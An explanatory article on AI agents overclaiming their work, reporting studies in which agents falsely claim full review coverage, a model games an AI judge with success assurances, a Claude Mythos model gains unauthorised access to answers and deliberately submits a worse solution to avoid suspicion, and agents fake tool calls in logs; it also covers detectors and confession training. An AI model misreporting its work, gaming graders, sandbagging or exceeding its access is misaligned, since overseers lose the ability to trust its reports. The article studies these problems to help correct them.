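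In one of these cases, a server kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every command to create a table, because each began with a comment. The agent did change the code, but it had no evidence that the change worked.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent models on reviews of documents and code. They set feasible tasks with material that fitted in each model's context window, and asked each agent in the prompt to describe the scope of its review. An agent got credit for a file if even one distinctive line of it appeared in a tool result. The table gives the share of runs with each result for some of the models.

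| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Four in five of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The researchers had designed the tasks to be long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. In a further experiment, requiring six of the models to delegate to other agents increased the number of files read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete didn't disclose that they were.

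The reviews also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file and 77% for agents that admitted a gap. Rewarding agents for the number of defects they found would therefore have given false claims higher scores, on average, than honest admissions. Part of this difference is because many admissions came from a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. Even so, labeling the quality of the work is a poor substitute for labeling whether the report is true.

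### How much of this comes from the training?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders reward work that looks complete, but they didn't test that explanation. They cite OpenAI, which said that o3, its 2025 reasoning model, made false claims about its actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the test came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The test didn't include a version without the new training, so it can't show whether the training helped.

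Yang and colleagues cite a clearer example from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learns to predict what tools will return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores an AI judge gave it as a reward but did not make the predictions more accurate. An automatic check of the result would not have rewarded the assurances.

The best evidence about reinforcement learning itself comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied copies of one model saved during an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two. The model then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by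 breaking a promise to be honest.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was less honest than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and more honest when they described one that rewards honesty. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. Similarly, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on coding style over those of users or developers. The result comes from one training run, and the copies are not the version OpenAI released. The comparison also can't separate the effect of correctness labels from the effects of the tasks, the graders' flaws and the amount of training.

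Developers now report on these problems in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures false claims of completed work in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

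The system cards also describe models gaming graders. Højmark and colleagues report that early training copies of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the right answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that the behaviour occurs in recent models but can't establish its cause, since a system card doesn't compare versions of a model that differ only in their reward.

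Outcome-based training can reasonably be blamed for suppressed abstention and for bluffing in the small models, because in both cases the researchers changed only the reward. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on false reports of work. Released agents have also learned from human writing, human preferences and AI judges, any of which could encourage confident claims of success.

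### Grading the report separately from the work

When one reward covers both an agent's work and its report on that work, admitting a failure can lower the reward. Suppose a grader reads only the final message and gives 1 point for a review that appears complete. An agent that skipped three files would get the point if it claimed to have read them, but not if it admitted skipping them.

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) separated the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the method, the model gives its main answer and then writes a confession, and the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the task went. A model that earned its task reward dishonestly therefore loses no reward by confessing. But the main answer is still rewarded as before, so it may still be misleading, and users who read only that answer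 don't benefit from the confession.

Someone or something also has to check the confession. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a work report with the preceding log. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. That was about 13 points higher than the same model with a one-line instruction. Such a detector could supply the missing label on whether a report is true, at least when the log is reliable. But logs can also be faked. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

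Supervised training can also target self-reports. *Split Personality Training* cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. This transfer would be useful because factual mistakes are easier to label than hidden goals.

*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore can't harm the model's task performance. It also can't make the model's ordinary answers more honest, so a developer has to switch the reporter on and read its output.
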